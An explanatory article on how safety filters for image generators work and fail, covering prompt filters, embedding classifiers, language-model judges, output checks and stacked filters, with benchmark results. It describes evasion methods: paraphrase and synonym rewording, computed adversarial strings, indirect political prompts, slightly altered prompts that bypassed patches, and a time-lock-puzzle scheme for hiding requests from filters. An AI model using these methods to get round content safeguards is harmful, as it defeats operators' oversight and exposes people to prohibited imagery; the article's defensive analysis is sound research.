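
A prompt filter uses only the text of a request to predict whether the resulting picture would be prohibited. The generator processes the same text differently, so the filter can score a prompt as harmless even though the generator turns it into a prohibited picture. Someone who rewords a prohibited request is looking for such a prompt.

### Two functions of the same text

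Let s(p) be the filter's score for a prompt p, and τ the threshold at which it blocks. The generator D takes the prompt and some starting noise z and makes the picture D(p, z). Let H be 1 for a picture that breaks the rules and 0 for one that doesn't. A prohibited request gets past the prompt filter when

s(p) < τ and H(D(p, z)) = 1

and the filter wrongly blocks a harmless request when

s(p) ≥ τ and H(D(p, z)) = 0

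A perfect prompt filter would block exactly the prompts that make the generator produce prohibited pictures. Training doesn't ensure this, because developers typically train the filter on labelled text and the generator on captioned pictures. Because of the noise used in generation, the same prompt can also produce a prohibited picture on one run and a harmless one on the next, so a filter can only estimate the probability that a prompt will produce a prohibited picture.

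Suppose an operator tried to ban pictures of lighthouses by blocking prompts that contain the word "lighthouse". The filter would catch "a lighthouse in fog", but it would miss a paraphrase, which changes the wording and keeps the meaning. Given a request for a white tower on a headland with a lamp at the top to guide ships, a generator would probably still draw a lighthouse. The filter could just as easily block a harmless prompt, such as "a lighthouse keeper's cat asleep on a rug", even though the picture needn't contain a lighthouse.

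Rewording a prompt can also lose the meaning the attacker wanted to keep. "A tall building by the sea" would pass almost any filter that blocks lighthouses, but the generator might well draw a hotel. Jin and colleagues measured this loss by running five published attacks on 400 prohibited prompts, using seven open generators protected by a prompt filter and an output check. Two of the attacks got about half or more of their prompts past both filters, but people confirmed a harmful picture for at most 8 percent. Much of the gap probably comes from prompts that lost their prohibited meaning along with their prohibited wording.

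### Word lists

The simplest prompt filter blocks any request that contains a term on a list. Rewording a request gets it past the filter only if it removes the listed terms, for example by replacing them with synonyms, descriptions or translations. An operator can lengthen the list, but many of the new entries will have innocent uses, so the filter will also block harmless requests, such as one for a fashion shoot if "shoot" is banned.

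In *Latent Guard*, Liu, Khakzar and colleagues (2024) tested how synonyms affect such a list. They took 145 harmful concepts, had a language model write prompts around them, and mixed these with an equal number of harmless prompts. A list of the 145 concepts classified 89.5 percent of the prompts correctly. When the language model replaced the listed concepts with synonyms, accuracy fell to 48.2 percent. A filter that blocked nothing would have scored 50 percent on this mix, so the list was now blocking harmless prompts slightly more often than harmful ones.

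### Embedding classifiers and Latent Guard

An embedding classifier scores the prompt's embedding instead of its words, either with a trained network or by cosine similarity to each concept on a list. Synonyms usually have similar embeddings, so replacing a word with a synonym should change the score only a little.

The method is weaker when one embedding represents a whole scene, because a single prohibited element in a long description may change the embedding very little. When Liu and colleagues used plain CLIP similarity as a filter for the same 145 concepts, it correctly classified only 67.2 percent of the original prompts and 57.2 percent of those with synonyms. An attacker can also use the encoder to find an odd string of characters whose embedding is nearly the same as that of the prohibited request. CLIP similarity did little better than chance on such strings.

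Latent Guard, the filter that Liu and colleagues built, addresses the dilution problem by examining the prompt once for each banned concept. It works on top of the generator's own text encoder, which it leaves unchanged. For each concept c, a small added network compares the concept with every piece of the prompt and gives each piece a weight:

weights = softmax(Q Kᵀ / √d)

Q is computed from the concept and K from the prompt, d is the length of the lists of numbers being compared, and softmax turns the results into positive weights that add up to 1. If the concept is "murder" and the prompt describes a man being murdered, most of the weight should fall on the verb. The network then uses the weights to build an embedding of the prompt for that one concept, h(p, c), and a separate embedding of the concept, h(c). The filter blocks the prompt if, for any concept on the list,

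1 − cos(h(c), h(p, c)) < γ

where γ is the threshold. The left side, called the cosine distance, is small when the two embeddings are similar.

For each harmful prompt, a language model writes a harmless version by removing the prohibited concept and leaving the rest of the sentence unchanged. Training makes the concept stand out by pulling the harmful prompt towards it and pushing the harmless version and unrelated prompts away. Without any harmless prompts in training, the AUROC on synonyms fell from 0.914 to 0.607, presumably because the network could then recognise a prompt by its context and ignore the concept.

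Latent Guard correctly classified 86.7 percent of the prompts about 145 concepts it had never trained on. Its accuracy fell to 82.4 percent when the researchers replaced the concepts with synonyms, and to 81.9 percent when they used text computed against the encoder instead. An operator can therefore add a concept, such as a new president's name, without retraining the network. The filter takes about a millisecond to check a prompt against 578 concepts. A language model with seven billion parameters took 383 milliseconds per prompt and was less accurate on the plain prompts and the synonyms, but more accurate on the computed text, at 86.2 percent.

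Half the prompts were harmless, so an accuracy of 86.7 percent means that the share of prohibited prompts missed and the share of harmless prompts blocked add up to about 27 percent. No public image service could accept that if much of it came from blocking harmless requests. The filter also depends on its list of concepts. When Liu and colleagues kept only a tenth of them, accuracy on one outside collection of prompts fell from 79.4 to 54.8 percent.

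Latent Guard's AUROC was only 0.749 on another outside collection, based on the widely used I2P prompts. Bad labels may partly explain the low score. When Jin and colleagues had people relabel I2P, 36 percent of its supposedly harmful prompts were found to be safe or irrelevant, and another 35 percent concerned copyright.

The results on computed text also call for caution because Liu and colleagues made all of it with one existing technique. *AEIOU* (2024), which presents another prompt defence, warns that a defence that resists one family of attacks may not resist prompts made in a different way.

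### Filtering what the generator receives

The mismatch would shrink if the filter checked the generator's version of the request instead of the user's. GuardT2I, another defence from 2024, attempts this with a language model trained to turn the text encoder's numerical version of the prompt back into readable text. The filter then checks that text for prohibited words and compares it with the original prompt. A harmless prompt should come back with roughly the same meaning. If a meaningless string comes back as a clear request for something prohibited, the filter can detect both the prohibited wording and the poor match with the original prompt.

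In the lighthouse example, the decoded text might contain the word "lighthouse", which an ordinary word list could catch. A person can also read the decoded text to see why the filter blocked a request, which a score alone wouldn't show. However, if the decoder leaves out a detail that the generator then draws, the filter misses it, and if the decoder adds something prohibited, the filter blocks a harmless request. A generator with a different text encoder would also need a new decoder.

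*SafeGuider* (2025) gives some evidence that filtering the encoder's output makes evasion harder. Its filter examines one embedding that the text encoder produces for the end of the prompt. The researchers tested it against an attacker who knows the filter and optimises prompts both to fool it and to produce prohibited pictures. For most prompts the two aims conflicted, and the optimised prompts that passed the filter produced only safe pictures. Altering the embedding directly also fooled the filter, but the researchers could not turn the altered embedding back into a prompt that anyone could type.

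However, the denoising network generates the picture from the text encoder's output, and it can add content that isn't obvious from that output.

### Language-model judges

A language-model judge receives the operator's rules and the prompt, then returns a verdict. Some newer judges first reason about what the user is trying to obtain. A judge like this should handle most synonyms, descriptions and common languages, because it can work out what a description refers to. Its verdict is less consistent when the prohibited meaning depends on how harmless-looking parts of the request relate to each other, or on a reference it doesn't recognise. It may also misjudge intent, since a novelist and a propagandist can write the same prompt.

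Jin and colleagues' benchmark, JailbreakDiffBench, compares all three kinds of filter on the same prompts. It has 10,000 harmless prompts from real users of an image generator and 3,750 prohibited prompts from sources that include earlier benchmarks and online forums. People checked the labels and discarded 37 percent of the candidate prohibited prompts as safe or irrelevant. The benchmark also includes 2,000 prompts that researchers had altered to evade filters in an earlier attack study.

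The table gives percentages. The figures for plain prohibited prompts are averages across nine categories, weighted by the number of prompts in each.

| Filter | Type | Plain prohibited prompts caught | Altered prompts caught | Harmless prompts blocked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NSFW-Word-Matcher | word list | 17 | 13 | 1.6 |
| DistilBERT Text Checker | embedding classifier | 46 | 97 | 2.2 |
| NSFW-Text-Classifier | embedding classifier | 77 | 96 | 14.6 |
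| OpenAI moderation | commercial service | 30 | 70 | 0.1 |
| Google moderation | commercial service | 74 | 80 | 9.6 |
| GPT-4o-mini | language-model judge | 79 | 93 | 13.8 |
| GPT-4o | language-model judge | 90 | 93 | 54.8 |

The word list caught only 10 percent of the hateful prompts and 21 percent of those about violence or physical harm, even before anyone reworded them. OpenAI's service caught more harmful prompts and blocked fewer harmless ones, so the word list's only advantage was its speed of one millisecond per prompt.

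Embedding classifiers and language models are more closely matched. NSFW-Text-Classifier, a small network that takes 18 milliseconds per prompt, did about as well as GPT-4o-mini. GPT-4o caught more than either but also had many false positives, which may be related to the benchmark's prohibition on copyright violations. Real users often name artists and film characters in their prompts, and GPT-4o flagged copyright problems much more readily than GPT-4o-mini. All of these models are now old, so the figures are a poor guide to how well the best current models detect prohibited prompts.

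A filter's accuracy depends on its instructions as well as its model. When the researchers added labelled examples to GPT-4o-mini's instructions, it blocked fewer harmless prompts (6.7 percent, down from 13.8) but also caught fewer plain prohibited ones (69 percent, down from 79). At those rates, out of 1,000 harmless requests and ten prohibited ones, the version with examples would wrongly block 67 and correctly block about seven. If prohibited requests are rarer than that, as they may well be on a popular service, wrong refusals would outnumber correct ones by even more.

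Every filter in the table except the word list caught a larger share of the altered prompts than of the plain ones. This doesn't show that rewording makes a request easier to catch, because all the altered prompts derive from one method and some contain strings that aren't words, which makes them look suspicious. GPT-4o caught 99 percent of the altered prompts, but only 88 percent in a version with those strings removed. A high score on a fixed set of old attack prompts is weak evidence of how a filter would handle a fluent paraphrase.

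The study's accuracy figure for Llama-Guard-3 doesn't fit the benchmark's totals. The benchmark has 15,750 prompts, 10,000 of them harmless, so a filter that blocks nothing should score 63 percent, not 68. Either the published figure is wrong or the model was tested on a different set of prompts, so its result is best ignored.

OpenAI's card for Images 2.0 gives newer figures, in which the prompt layer's catch rate was 77.2 percent in standard mode but only 47.8 percent in thinking mode. The thinking model also produced fewer prohibited pictures in the first place, in 6.7 percent of attempts compared with 22.0 percent. OpenAI trained it to turn risky requests into safe pictures. The model probably handles the most obvious requests itself, which would leave the prompt layer with cases where the harm is hard to detect from the wording.

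Grading prompts by risk may reduce the harm from false positives. A filter that can only block or pass must either refuse a doubtful request or risk allowing a harmful one. *InGuard* (2026) instead blocks the worst requests, rewrites risky ones to make the picture safe while keeping as much of the user's intent as possible, and lets the rest through with a further check during generation. In tests on five open generators, 97.9 to 98.8 percent of results were safe. The system also interfered with 57.5 to 73.5 percent fewer harmless requests than a conventional filter placed outside the generator. These are the developers' own results, and the last figure is a relative reduction, so it doesn't show how many harmless requests the system still interferes with.

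### Public figures and extremist symbols

Political images are hard for prompt filters because the harm often comes from a combination of elements. A politician's name is harmless, and so is a museum's request for a picture of an extremist flag, but a realistic picture of the politician holding the flag could serve as fake news.

*PC2* (Choi, Seo and colleagues, 2026), a study for the CCS security conference, tested 240 requests for such pictures, involving 36 public figures. In 121 requests, a person was paired with a sensitive object or gesture, and the other 119 put a sensitive slogan in the picture. The researchers used ChatGPT's web interface in November 2025, with three language models in front of the same image generator. All three blocked every plain request.

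The filters often failed to connect the person with the sensitive symbol or slogan when the wording was indirect. Through GPT-4o, 86.3 percent of the reworded requests succeeded, compared with 68.3 percent through GPT-5 and 76.3 percent through GPT-5.1. A request counted as successful only if the person in the picture was recognisable and the political meaning was preserved.

The judging was better than in many attack studies because people judged the images using guidelines they had agreed on beforehand. In a pilot with 20 images, their agreement (kappa) was 0.84, far higher than for hate or graphic violence in the RISE study. However, apparently only one annotator judged each of the final images. The researchers also tuned their method to each language model and sometimes had to send a follow-up message before the model would make a picture. The percentages therefore reflect how often a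 determined attacker succeeds and would overstate the chance of success on a first try. OpenAI has since replaced the image generator they tested.

In a smaller test on Google's Nano Banana Pro, 76.7 percent of the plain requests produced a picture, and rewording raised this only to 85.4 percent. Rewording can't help much where the prompt filter stops few requests. Some of the pictures may not break Google's rules.

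Choi and colleagues also built a two-part defence that needs no new training. The first part works on the text: a language model infers which country the request concerns and translates the whole request into one relevant language before the filter checks it. This alone cut the success rates to between 14 and 18 percent. The remaining requests got through because translation leaves indirect descriptions in place.

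The second component is an output check, an existing model that accepts images and written policies. The researchers gave it a policy on political images that required it to consider the person and the symbol together. On 207 prohibited pictures from the attack, the new policy raised the share it caught from 15.9 to 47.8 percent, with one false positive among 207 harmless pictures of politicians. Of the original 240 requests on GPT-4o, 44 had got past the translation step. The output check stopped 16 of those, leaving 28, or 11.7 percent of the original requests.

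This is a large improvement for two components that an operator could add quickly. But the researchers tested the defence against an attack that predated it, and an attacker who knew about the translation step could adapt. The false-positive figure covers only the output check, so it doesn't measure how often the translation step would make the filter refuse ordinary requests in mixed or less common languages.

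### A harmless request with violent results

In all the cases so far, the attacker hides a prohibited subject. In June 2026, the British security company Mindgard reported a failure in which the prompt had no such subject to hide. According to Capital FM's *ChatGPT can be made to generate sexualised and violent images, researchers find*, a republished BBC report, the company slightly altered a widely shared prompt meant to produce humorous results. ChatGPT, running OpenAI's GPT-5.4, responded with graphic pictures. The BBC saw the prompt and chose not to publish it. Mindgard's founder, Peter Garraghan, was particularly concerned that the prompt didn't specify what the pictures should depict, according to another copy of the report on MyJoyOnline.

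The pictures included a man with a severe head injury and a young woman covered in blood, according to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Rushes To Stop ChatGPT Creating Fake 'S\*\* Crime Scene' Images*. Mindgard says it reported the problem to OpenAI in May and received an automated reply. Its researchers believe OpenAI then tried to block the prompt, but that minor changes to it got around the block. After the BBC enquired, OpenAI said it had "introduced additional safeguards against this type of prompt". The researchers said further small changes still produced disturbing pictures.

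A closer check of the user's words might not have helped here, because they contained no violence and the system added it somewhere between the request and the finished picture. A filter that checks the text sent to the image generator, as OpenAI's monitor for Images 2.0 does, could catch violence that the chatbot added to that text. If that text is also harmless, only a check of the finished picture can catch the violence. Some of Mindgard's pictures may have passed both kinds of check, though the reports don't specify which image model or safeguards were used.

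The case shows that the failure can happen, but not how often, because Mindgard gave no success rate. Mindgard also has a commercial interest in finding such problems. In July, Axios' *Grok jailbreak creates sexual, violent images* (2026) described Mindgard's claim that the same technique worked on Grok, SpaceXAI's chatbot. When Axios tried the prompt, Grok repeatedly refused. Mindgard replied that repeated attempts can eventually succeed. This is plausible for a system that involves chance, but the reply leaves open how many attempts are needed.

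### What the intractability theorem covers

Developers keep patching prompt filters, and researchers keep getting around the patches. In *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025) prove that for some language models, no efficient prompt filter can end this cycle. Their result holds only under certain conditions, which are easy to leave out of a summary.

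The filter may train on real data and on the model's answers to test prompts, but in use it doesn't have full access to the model's internals and must run much faster than the model. There must be many different innocent prompts, and the filter must accept nearly all of them, so it can't simply block everything. The proof also assumes that time-lock puzzles exist, which a person can create quickly but nobody else can solve without a set amount of computing time, even with many computers working in parallel.

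Under these conditions, by the theorem, for any source of innocent prompts there is a second source that generates prompts about as fast, and a language model that produces harmful outputs in response to the second source's prompts. No filter that runs much faster than that model can tell the two sources' prompts apart.

The puzzle in the proof uses repeated squaring. Choose two large prime numbers, multiply them to get n, pick a number r, and ask for

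r^(2^t) mod n

which is the remainder after dividing the huge power by n. Someone who has only n must, as far as anyone knows, square r, take the remainder, and repeat this t times in order. Someone who knows the two primes has a shortcut. With primes 7 and 11, n is 77. Take r = 2 and t = 10, so the exponent is 1,024. The slow route takes ten squarings. The shortcut is to reduce the exponent to its remainder after division by (7 − 1)(11 − 1), or 60. That remainder is 4, and 2⁴ gives the answer, 16. For real puzzles, the primes are so large that nobody can find them from n in a reasonable time.

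In the proof, an attacker encrypts a harmful request with the answer to such a puzzle. The puzzle and the encrypted request together look like random bits. The attacker feeds them to a program that uses random bits to choose the words of innocent prompts. The resulting prompt looks ordinary and has practically the same statistics as any other. The language model in the theorem can recover the bits from the words, solve the puzzle, decrypt the request and carry it out. A fast filter can't solve the puzzle in time, and if it could still tell these prompts from innocent ones, that would contradict the assumption that the puzzle is slow to solve.

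The theorem proves that such a model exists, not that ChatGPT or any image generator is one. A model is unlikely to solve puzzles hidden in its prompts unless somebody built it to. Ball and colleagues concede that their model may behave in a contrived way, but they argue that apparently artificial weaknesses in cryptography have later turned into real attacks, and cite the theft of more than $60 million from Ethereum smart contracts in 2016. That is a good reason not to promise that a filter will catch everything, but it doesn't show how often actual filters fail. A filter that catches 90 percent of prohibited requests from real users is useful even if a specially built model could defeat it.

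Several of the defences above also don't fully meet the theorem's conditions. An operator that runs its own generator can give the filter access to the generator's internals, and Latent Guard, GuardT2I and SafeGuider all use the text encoder's output. The operator can also run a slower filter. Ball and colleagues object that a filter as capable as the model would need to be trustworthy, and that one might then use it instead of the model. This objection is stronger for chatbots than for image generators, because a language model that judges requests well can't necessarily generate images.

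The condition about speed has a practical counterpart. If a filter that uses little compute handles fewer languages or cultural references than the generator, an attacker can exploit the gaps without any cryptography. Choi and colleagues' results are consistent with this, though the theorem doesn't predict them.

Ball and colleagues prove a similar result for filters that inspect outputs, even when the filter has more computing time than the model. The result applies where harm is hard to recognise from the output alone, as in a business plan that quietly excludes certain customers. Where harm is easy to recognise, they note, an output filter is trivial to build. Images vary in how easily their harm can be recognised. Blood is usually visible in the finished image, but whether an image is propaganda may depend on who publishes it and why.

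## Checks on the finished image

An output check scores the finished picture, D(p, z), and ignores the prompt, p, so rewording a prompt doesn't change the verdict unless it changes the picture. A request for a white tower with a lamp at the top may get past a prompt filter that bans lighthouses, but the output check still receives a picture of a lighthouse.

An output check also does not have to predict what a particular generator will draw. *Wukong Framework for Not Safe For Work Detection in Text-to-Image systems* (Liu, Zhang and Long, 2025) criticises text filters for overlooking differences in what generators draw.

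Rewording the prompt can still help an attacker indirectly, because a different prompt usually produces a different picture, which the check may fail to catch. The check is most likely to miss a prohibited picture that shows a subject it was not built to recognise, shows a familiar subject in an unusual style, or combines harmless parts into a prohibited whole.

### The original Stable Diffusion checker

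When Stability AI released Stable Diffusion to the public in August 2022, the software included an output check but no explanation of what it blocked. Rando, Paleka and colleagues (2022), in *Red-Teaming the Stable Diffusion Safety Filter*, worked this out from the public code. The checker uses CLIP to turn the picture into an embedding, f(x), and compares it with 17 stored embeddings, c₁ to c₁₇. Each of these stands for a short text that describes something prohibited. The checker replaces the picture with a black image if, for any i from 1 to 17,

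cos(f(x), cᵢ) > τᵢ

where τᵢ is the threshold for that concept. This works because CLIP's training gives a picture and its caption similar embeddings. The developers could therefore describe what they wanted to block in words, without collecting thousands of prohibited pictures to train on.

The code contains three more embeddings for "special care" concepts, all of which describe children. If a picture is close enough to one of them, the checker lowers all 17 thresholds, making it more likely to block the picture.

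The developers had published the 17 concepts only as lists of numbers, to limit users' exposure to explicit terms. Rando and colleagues recovered the exact text of 15 and found near-perfect matches for the other two. All 17 concerned nudity or sex, and the checker did not block the violent pictures that the researchers generated. A stricter threshold would not have fixed this, because a picture of a killing need not resemble any of the stored concepts.

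The checker also missed sexual content that made up only part of a detailed picture, much as whole-prompt embeddings can miss one prohibited element in a long description. In a simplified calculation, the embedding of a picture with a single subject points exactly in that subject's direction, so the cosine similarity is 1. If four unrelated subjects contribute equally, the similarity to each is 1/√4, or 0.5, and with nine subjects it is 0.33. Real embeddings don't divide up this neatly, but content that would exceed a threshold on its own can easily fall below it as a small part of a scene.

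Rando and colleagues suggest dividing the picture into components and checking each one, or retraining CLIP to give explicit content more weight. *USD* (2025), a defence presented at the USENIX Security conference, uses a scene graph, which lists the people and objects in a picture and the relations between them. It does this because harm often lies in particular people or objects and is hard to detect from the features of the whole image.

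### How newer checks reach a verdict

A conventional image classifier usually has two parts. An extractor turns the picture into an embedding, and a smaller component, called the head, turns the embedding into a score. The simplest head is a weighted sum:

score = σ(w · f(x) + b)

The weights w and the constant b come from training on pictures that people have labelled, and σ maps the result to the range from 0 to 1. The developer no longer has to find a phrase for each prohibited concept, but the classifier can recognise only what it learned from the training pictures. To add a category, the developer generally has to collect more examples and retrain.

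*UnsafeBench* (Qu, Shen et al., 2024) compared five such classifiers, including the Stable Diffusion checker. Four of them used CLIP as their extractor. One of these four, Q16, learns one text embedding for acceptable pictures and another for unacceptable ones, then assigns each picture to the closer embedding. The fifth classifier, NudeNet, trains its whole network on labelled pictures without using an existing model.

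A vision-language judge is a language model that also accepts images. One part cuts the picture into small patches and converts each patch into numbers, and another translates those numbers into the form the language model uses for words. The language model then receives the picture together with written instructions, such as the operator's policy on violence, and generates a reply. The system converts this reply into a decision to block or pass the image, which can be simple if the model replies with a fixed label. Qu and colleagues' judges often replied in full sentences, so the researchers trained a small language model to sort the replies into safe, unsafe and uncertain.

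Because the policy is part of the input, an operator can change it without retraining the judge. SafeGuard-VL, the judge in *Towards Policy-Adaptive Image Guardrail* (2026), can pass a picture under one policy and block it under another. It first learns to recognise unsafe content and only then to apply policies, so that it doesn't just memorise one set of labels. *SafeVision* (2025) describes a similar judge that lets operators add new categories of harm in the policy text, which reduces the need for retraining. This would help if a new extremist group appeared, for example, although the judge would still have to recognise the group's symbols from the description.

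The instructions can make a large difference. With a bare request to classify pictures as safe or unsafe, GPT-4V, an early OpenAI model that accepts images, had an overall F1 score of 0.61 in Qu and colleagues' tests. F1 combines precision P and recall R into one number:

F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

F1 is high only if precision and recall are both high. Adding definitions of the prohibited content to the prompt raised F1 to 0.68, and also telling the model to ignore its own definition of unsafe images raised it to 0.71.

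Vision-language judges are slower and more expensive than conventional classifiers. GPT-4V took about three seconds and cost about two cents per picture, so checking 4 billion pictures a week would cost $80 million a week. Newer judges are designed to cost less. *Nemotron 3.5 Content Safety Moderator* (2026) presents a compact model that normally returns only safety labels and writes out its reasoning on request. Its developers recommend using the reasoning selectively, for audits and policy reviews.

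### Unusual styles and missed symbols

Qu and colleagues tested the five conventional classifiers and three vision-language judges on 10,146 labelled images. Some came from a large collection of web images, and the rest from a gallery of images made with generators such as Stable Diffusion. The table gives F1 scores for some of the classifiers. A dash means the classifier doesn't cover the category.

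| Classifier | Violence: web | Violence: AI-made | Hate: web | Hate: AI-made | Sexual: web | Sexual: AI-made |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion checker | – | – | – | – | 0.83 | 0.73 |
| Q16 | 0.69 | 0.61 | 0.64 | 0.34 | – | – |
| MultiHeaded | 0.25 | 0.53 | 0.32 | 0.23 | 0.69 | 0.82 |
| GPT-4V | 0.77 | 0.71 | 0.56 | 0.25 | 0.87 | 0.83 |

Three of the four did worse on AI-made pictures in every category the table gives for them, which is a problem for a component that checks only AI-made pictures. The exception, MultiHeaded, was trained only on AI-made pictures and did better on them for violence and sexual content, which suggests that the training data is at least partly responsible. The pattern doesn't hold for shocking images, where Q16 and GPT-4V both did better on AI-made pictures. F1 also depends on how many test pictures are prohibited, so some of the differences between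 columns may come from the mix of pictures.

Among the classifiers' errors, the researchers found many artistic pictures, such as stylised fight scenes, and many grids of small pictures. They then made artistic and grid versions of pictures that the classifiers had judged correctly. Accuracy generally fell as the style became stronger or the grid finer, but the test included only 17 original pictures after the researchers removed versions whose content had changed. It is also debatable whether a painted battle should count as violent. Qu and colleagues judged pictures by content and intention regardless of style, but an operator could reasonably allow more in a painting than in a photorealistic image.

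Hate was among the hardest categories. GPT-4V missed 14.4 percent of the hateful pictures and wrongly flagged 42.5 percent of the harmless ones in that category. Q16 missed 30.6 percent but wrongly flagged only 16.6 percent. Agreement among the human labelers was moderate across the whole collection (a kappa of 0.47), so some of the apparent errors are probably disagreements about the rules. Both classifiers also passed swastika tattoos and a common antisemitic caricature, which are clearer failures.

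These classifiers are old, and generators of that time often made pictures that looked like digital paintings. Current generators produce more photorealistic pictures, which may have reduced the gap for realistic ones.

Qu and colleagues also tested the classifiers they could run themselves against white-box adversarial perturbations. NudeNet was among the most vulnerable, and the vision-language judges were more robust. Most classifiers were easier to fool with AI-made pictures than with web images. The researchers' own judge, PerspectiveVision, was trained on many AI-made pictures and was more resistant to these attacks. On a hosted generator, the picture normally goes straight to the output check, so the user can't alter the pixels first. Perturbations are a greater concern where users upload pictures for editing or post them on a website that checks them.

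### Failures that carry over to commercial systems

In *Red-Teaming NSFW Image Classifiers as Text-to-Image Safeguards* (Findings of the ACL, 2026), Xie, Xie and colleagues generated 36,000 prohibited pictures to test newer classifiers. They found that classifiers can miss prohibited content when the harmless parts of a scene change. Classifiers such as GPT-4o and Gemini misclassified between 4.1 and 36 percent of the nude and sexual pictures. The researchers made the pictures to expose this weakness, so these figures don't show how often the classifiers fail on ordinary traffic.

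Xie and colleagues then used the failures to train a language model to rewrite prompts, which made evasion up to six times as likely. The main tests used open generators, but the failures carried over to four commercial systems: DALL·E 3 and Nano Banana for images, and Sora and Veo 3 for video. On DALL·E 3, the chance of getting a prohibited picture rose from zero to over 50 percent.

The last figure is hard to reconcile with the RISE study, in which people confirmed nudity for 13.3 percent of prompts on the same generator and confirmed no successes for three earlier attacks. Some of the gap may come from how success is judged, since strict human review in RISE nearly halved the automated judge's rate. A more lenient standard, or a judge with many false positives, would give a higher figure. For instance, only 35 percent of the DALL·E 3 images that InternVL2 flagged were real violations.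 At that precision, a reported rate of 50 percent would correspond to a true rate of about 18 percent.

The number of attempts could have a similar effect. If attempts were independent, making 15 pictures per prompt instead of three would raise the RISE rate to about 51 percent (1 − 0.867⁵). The starting prompts may also differ in difficulty, OpenAI may have changed its filters between the tests, or Xie and colleagues' attack may be better. Their claim that failures carry over is better supported than the 50 percent figure, because it requires only some successes on each commercial system.

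### Harmless parts, prohibited whole

In *Multimodal Pragmatic Jailbreak on Text-to-image Models*, Liu, Lai and colleagues (2025) tested whether a harmless picture and harmless written words could combine into a prohibited message. The nine generators they tested, including two commercial ones, produced unsafe content at rates from about 10 to 70 percent.

A filter that checks the picture and the words separately cannot detect a message that only the two together convey. Suppose an image classifier and a text classifier each give their part a score of 0.1, and the system blocks an image if either score reaches 0.5. The image passes, even if a person would find its meaning obvious. Lowering the threshold to 0.1 would catch it, but would also block every other image that scores at least 0.1 on either part.

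The classifier has to score the two parts jointly. A vision-language judge can do this in principle, since it can read words in the picture and relate them to the rest of the scene. It still has to recognize the reference and have a policy that covers the combination. Choi and colleagues' improved policy on political pictures required the judge to consider the person and the symbol together. This tripled the share the judge caught, but it still missed about half.

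### When two filters miss the same picture

Operators stack filters in the hope that one will catch what another misses. If two filters each miss 10 percent of prohibited pictures and their errors are independent, both miss 0.1 × 0.1, or 1 percent. If they miss exactly the same pictures, the second filter adds nothing and 10 percent still get through. For two filters with the same miss rate m, the general formula is

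share missed by both = m² + ρ · m(1 − m)

where ρ is the correlation between their errors, 0 if they are independent and 1 if they coincide. With m at 10 percent and a moderate correlation of 0.3, the two filters together miss 3.7 percent, almost four times as many as independence would suggest.

Two filters' errors become correlated when some pictures are harder than others for both. In a hypothetical set of 1,000 prohibited pictures, 900 are easy and 100 are hard. Each filter misses 2 percent of the easy pictures and 82 percent of the hard ones, for a total of 100 pictures, or 10 percent. Even if the filters err independently within each group, both will miss about 67 of the hard pictures and almost none of the easy ones. Adding the second filter therefore lowers the miss rate from 10 percent to only about 6.8 percent, rather than to the 1 percent expected if errors were independent across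 the whole set.

Classifiers trained on similar data can miss the same pictures. If two developers collect examples from the same parts of the web, both may have thousands of pictures of guns and none of an obscure militia's flag. Classifiers can also share a component. Four of the five conventional classifiers in UnsafeBench use CLIP, so none of the four can use a detail that CLIP's embedding leaves out. Even classifiers with different designs can fail on the same pictures. Q16 and GPT-4V missed the same 58 pictures with hateful content. Some overlap would occur by chance, but certain symbols recur in these pictures, which suggests that neither model had learned to recognize them as hateful.

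Filters miss a larger share of pictures when an attacker notices which requests succeed and submits only hard pictures. In the invented example, each filter misses 82 percent of the hard pictures, and 67 percent get past both. The 10 percent miss rate no longer applies because it was an average over easy and hard pictures. Xie and colleagues' results fit this pattern, since they trained their rewriting model on known failures and it found prompts that also worked on systems it hadn't trained against.

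Filters that examine different material should be less correlated. The published counts from OpenAI's Images 2.0 tests imply a correlation of about 0.07 between the prompt and image layers, which is close to independence. However, the tests used a fixed set of prompts, and the correlation could be much higher for prompts that someone chose because they passed both layers.

OpenAI's card for Images 2.5 gives results for the complete set of safeguards by category. The table shows the outcomes, in percent, of prompts designed to produce prohibited pictures. The last column is the percentage of prompts that ended in a prohibited picture being shown, counting only those that ended in either a block or a prohibited picture. Sunburst and Flare are the two Images 2.5 models.

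| Category and model | Safe picture | Blocked | Prohibited picture shown | Shown, as share of blocked and shown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual, Sunburst | 10.4 | 89.1 | 0.52 | 0.6 |
| Violence and gore, Sunburst | 83.1 | 16.3 | 0.64 | 3.8 |
| Violence and gore, Flare | 85.9 | 12.2 | 1.93 | 14 |
| Hate, Sunburst | 87.7 | 11.9 | 0.36 | 2.9 |
| Extremism, both models | 84.6 | 15.4 | 0.00 | 0 |

The final rates for sexual and violent content are both low, but for different reasons. Most violent prompts led to a safe picture, so the filters had relatively little left to stop. The rate for sexual prompts is low almost entirely because the filters worked well. When a prompt did not end in a safe picture, a prohibited picture was more likely to reach the user if the prompt was violent than if it was sexual. The last column is only a rough measure of how well the filters work, because some of the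 blocked requests might have produced harmless pictures.

The prompt sets behind the table are also small. The violence percentages are consistent with a set of 467 prompts, which would mean Sunburst produced three prohibited pictures and Flare nine. The extremism percentages are consistent with a set of only 39. With no failures in 39 attempts, the true failure rate could plausibly be as high as 7 percent, so OpenAI's result is encouraging but doesn't establish that the safeguards stop all extremist pictures.

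### What a stricter threshold achieves

An operator can also make an existing filter stricter. Kharlapenko and colleagues tested this with an open generator, FLUX.2, and an output check that used OpenAI's moderation service to score each picture for sexual content. They trained attack programs against a permissive check that blocked only pictures scoring at least 0.85, then tested them on the same generator with a strict check that blocked those scoring at least 0.05. The table gives the percentage of pictures that passed the check but broke the rules, according to the study's calibrated judge.

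| Attack and training signal | Trained and tested at 0.85 | Trained at 0.85, tested at 0.05 | Trained and tested at 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGPI, original judge | 2.9 | 0 | 0 |
| FGPI, calibrated judge | 8.3 | 0 | 0 |
| Curiosity, calibrated judge | 13.0 | 0 | 0 |

(Curiosity is an older attack method that also trains a language model to write prompts.)

The middle column shows that success against a permissive check did not carry over to a strict one. The programs had learned to produce prohibited pictures that scored below 0.85, but evidently few or none of these scored below 0.05. Training directly against the strict check did not help, because this kind of attack program learns from its successes and had almost none.

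This is good evidence that strictness can defeat some automated attacks, but the experiment covered only sexual content, one generator and two attack methods. Even with the threshold at 0.05, starting prompts written by people got past the check a few times during data collection. A threshold also works only on content that the classifier scores. Setting the Stable Diffusion checker's thresholds very low would have blocked a great many harmless pictures without making it detect violence.

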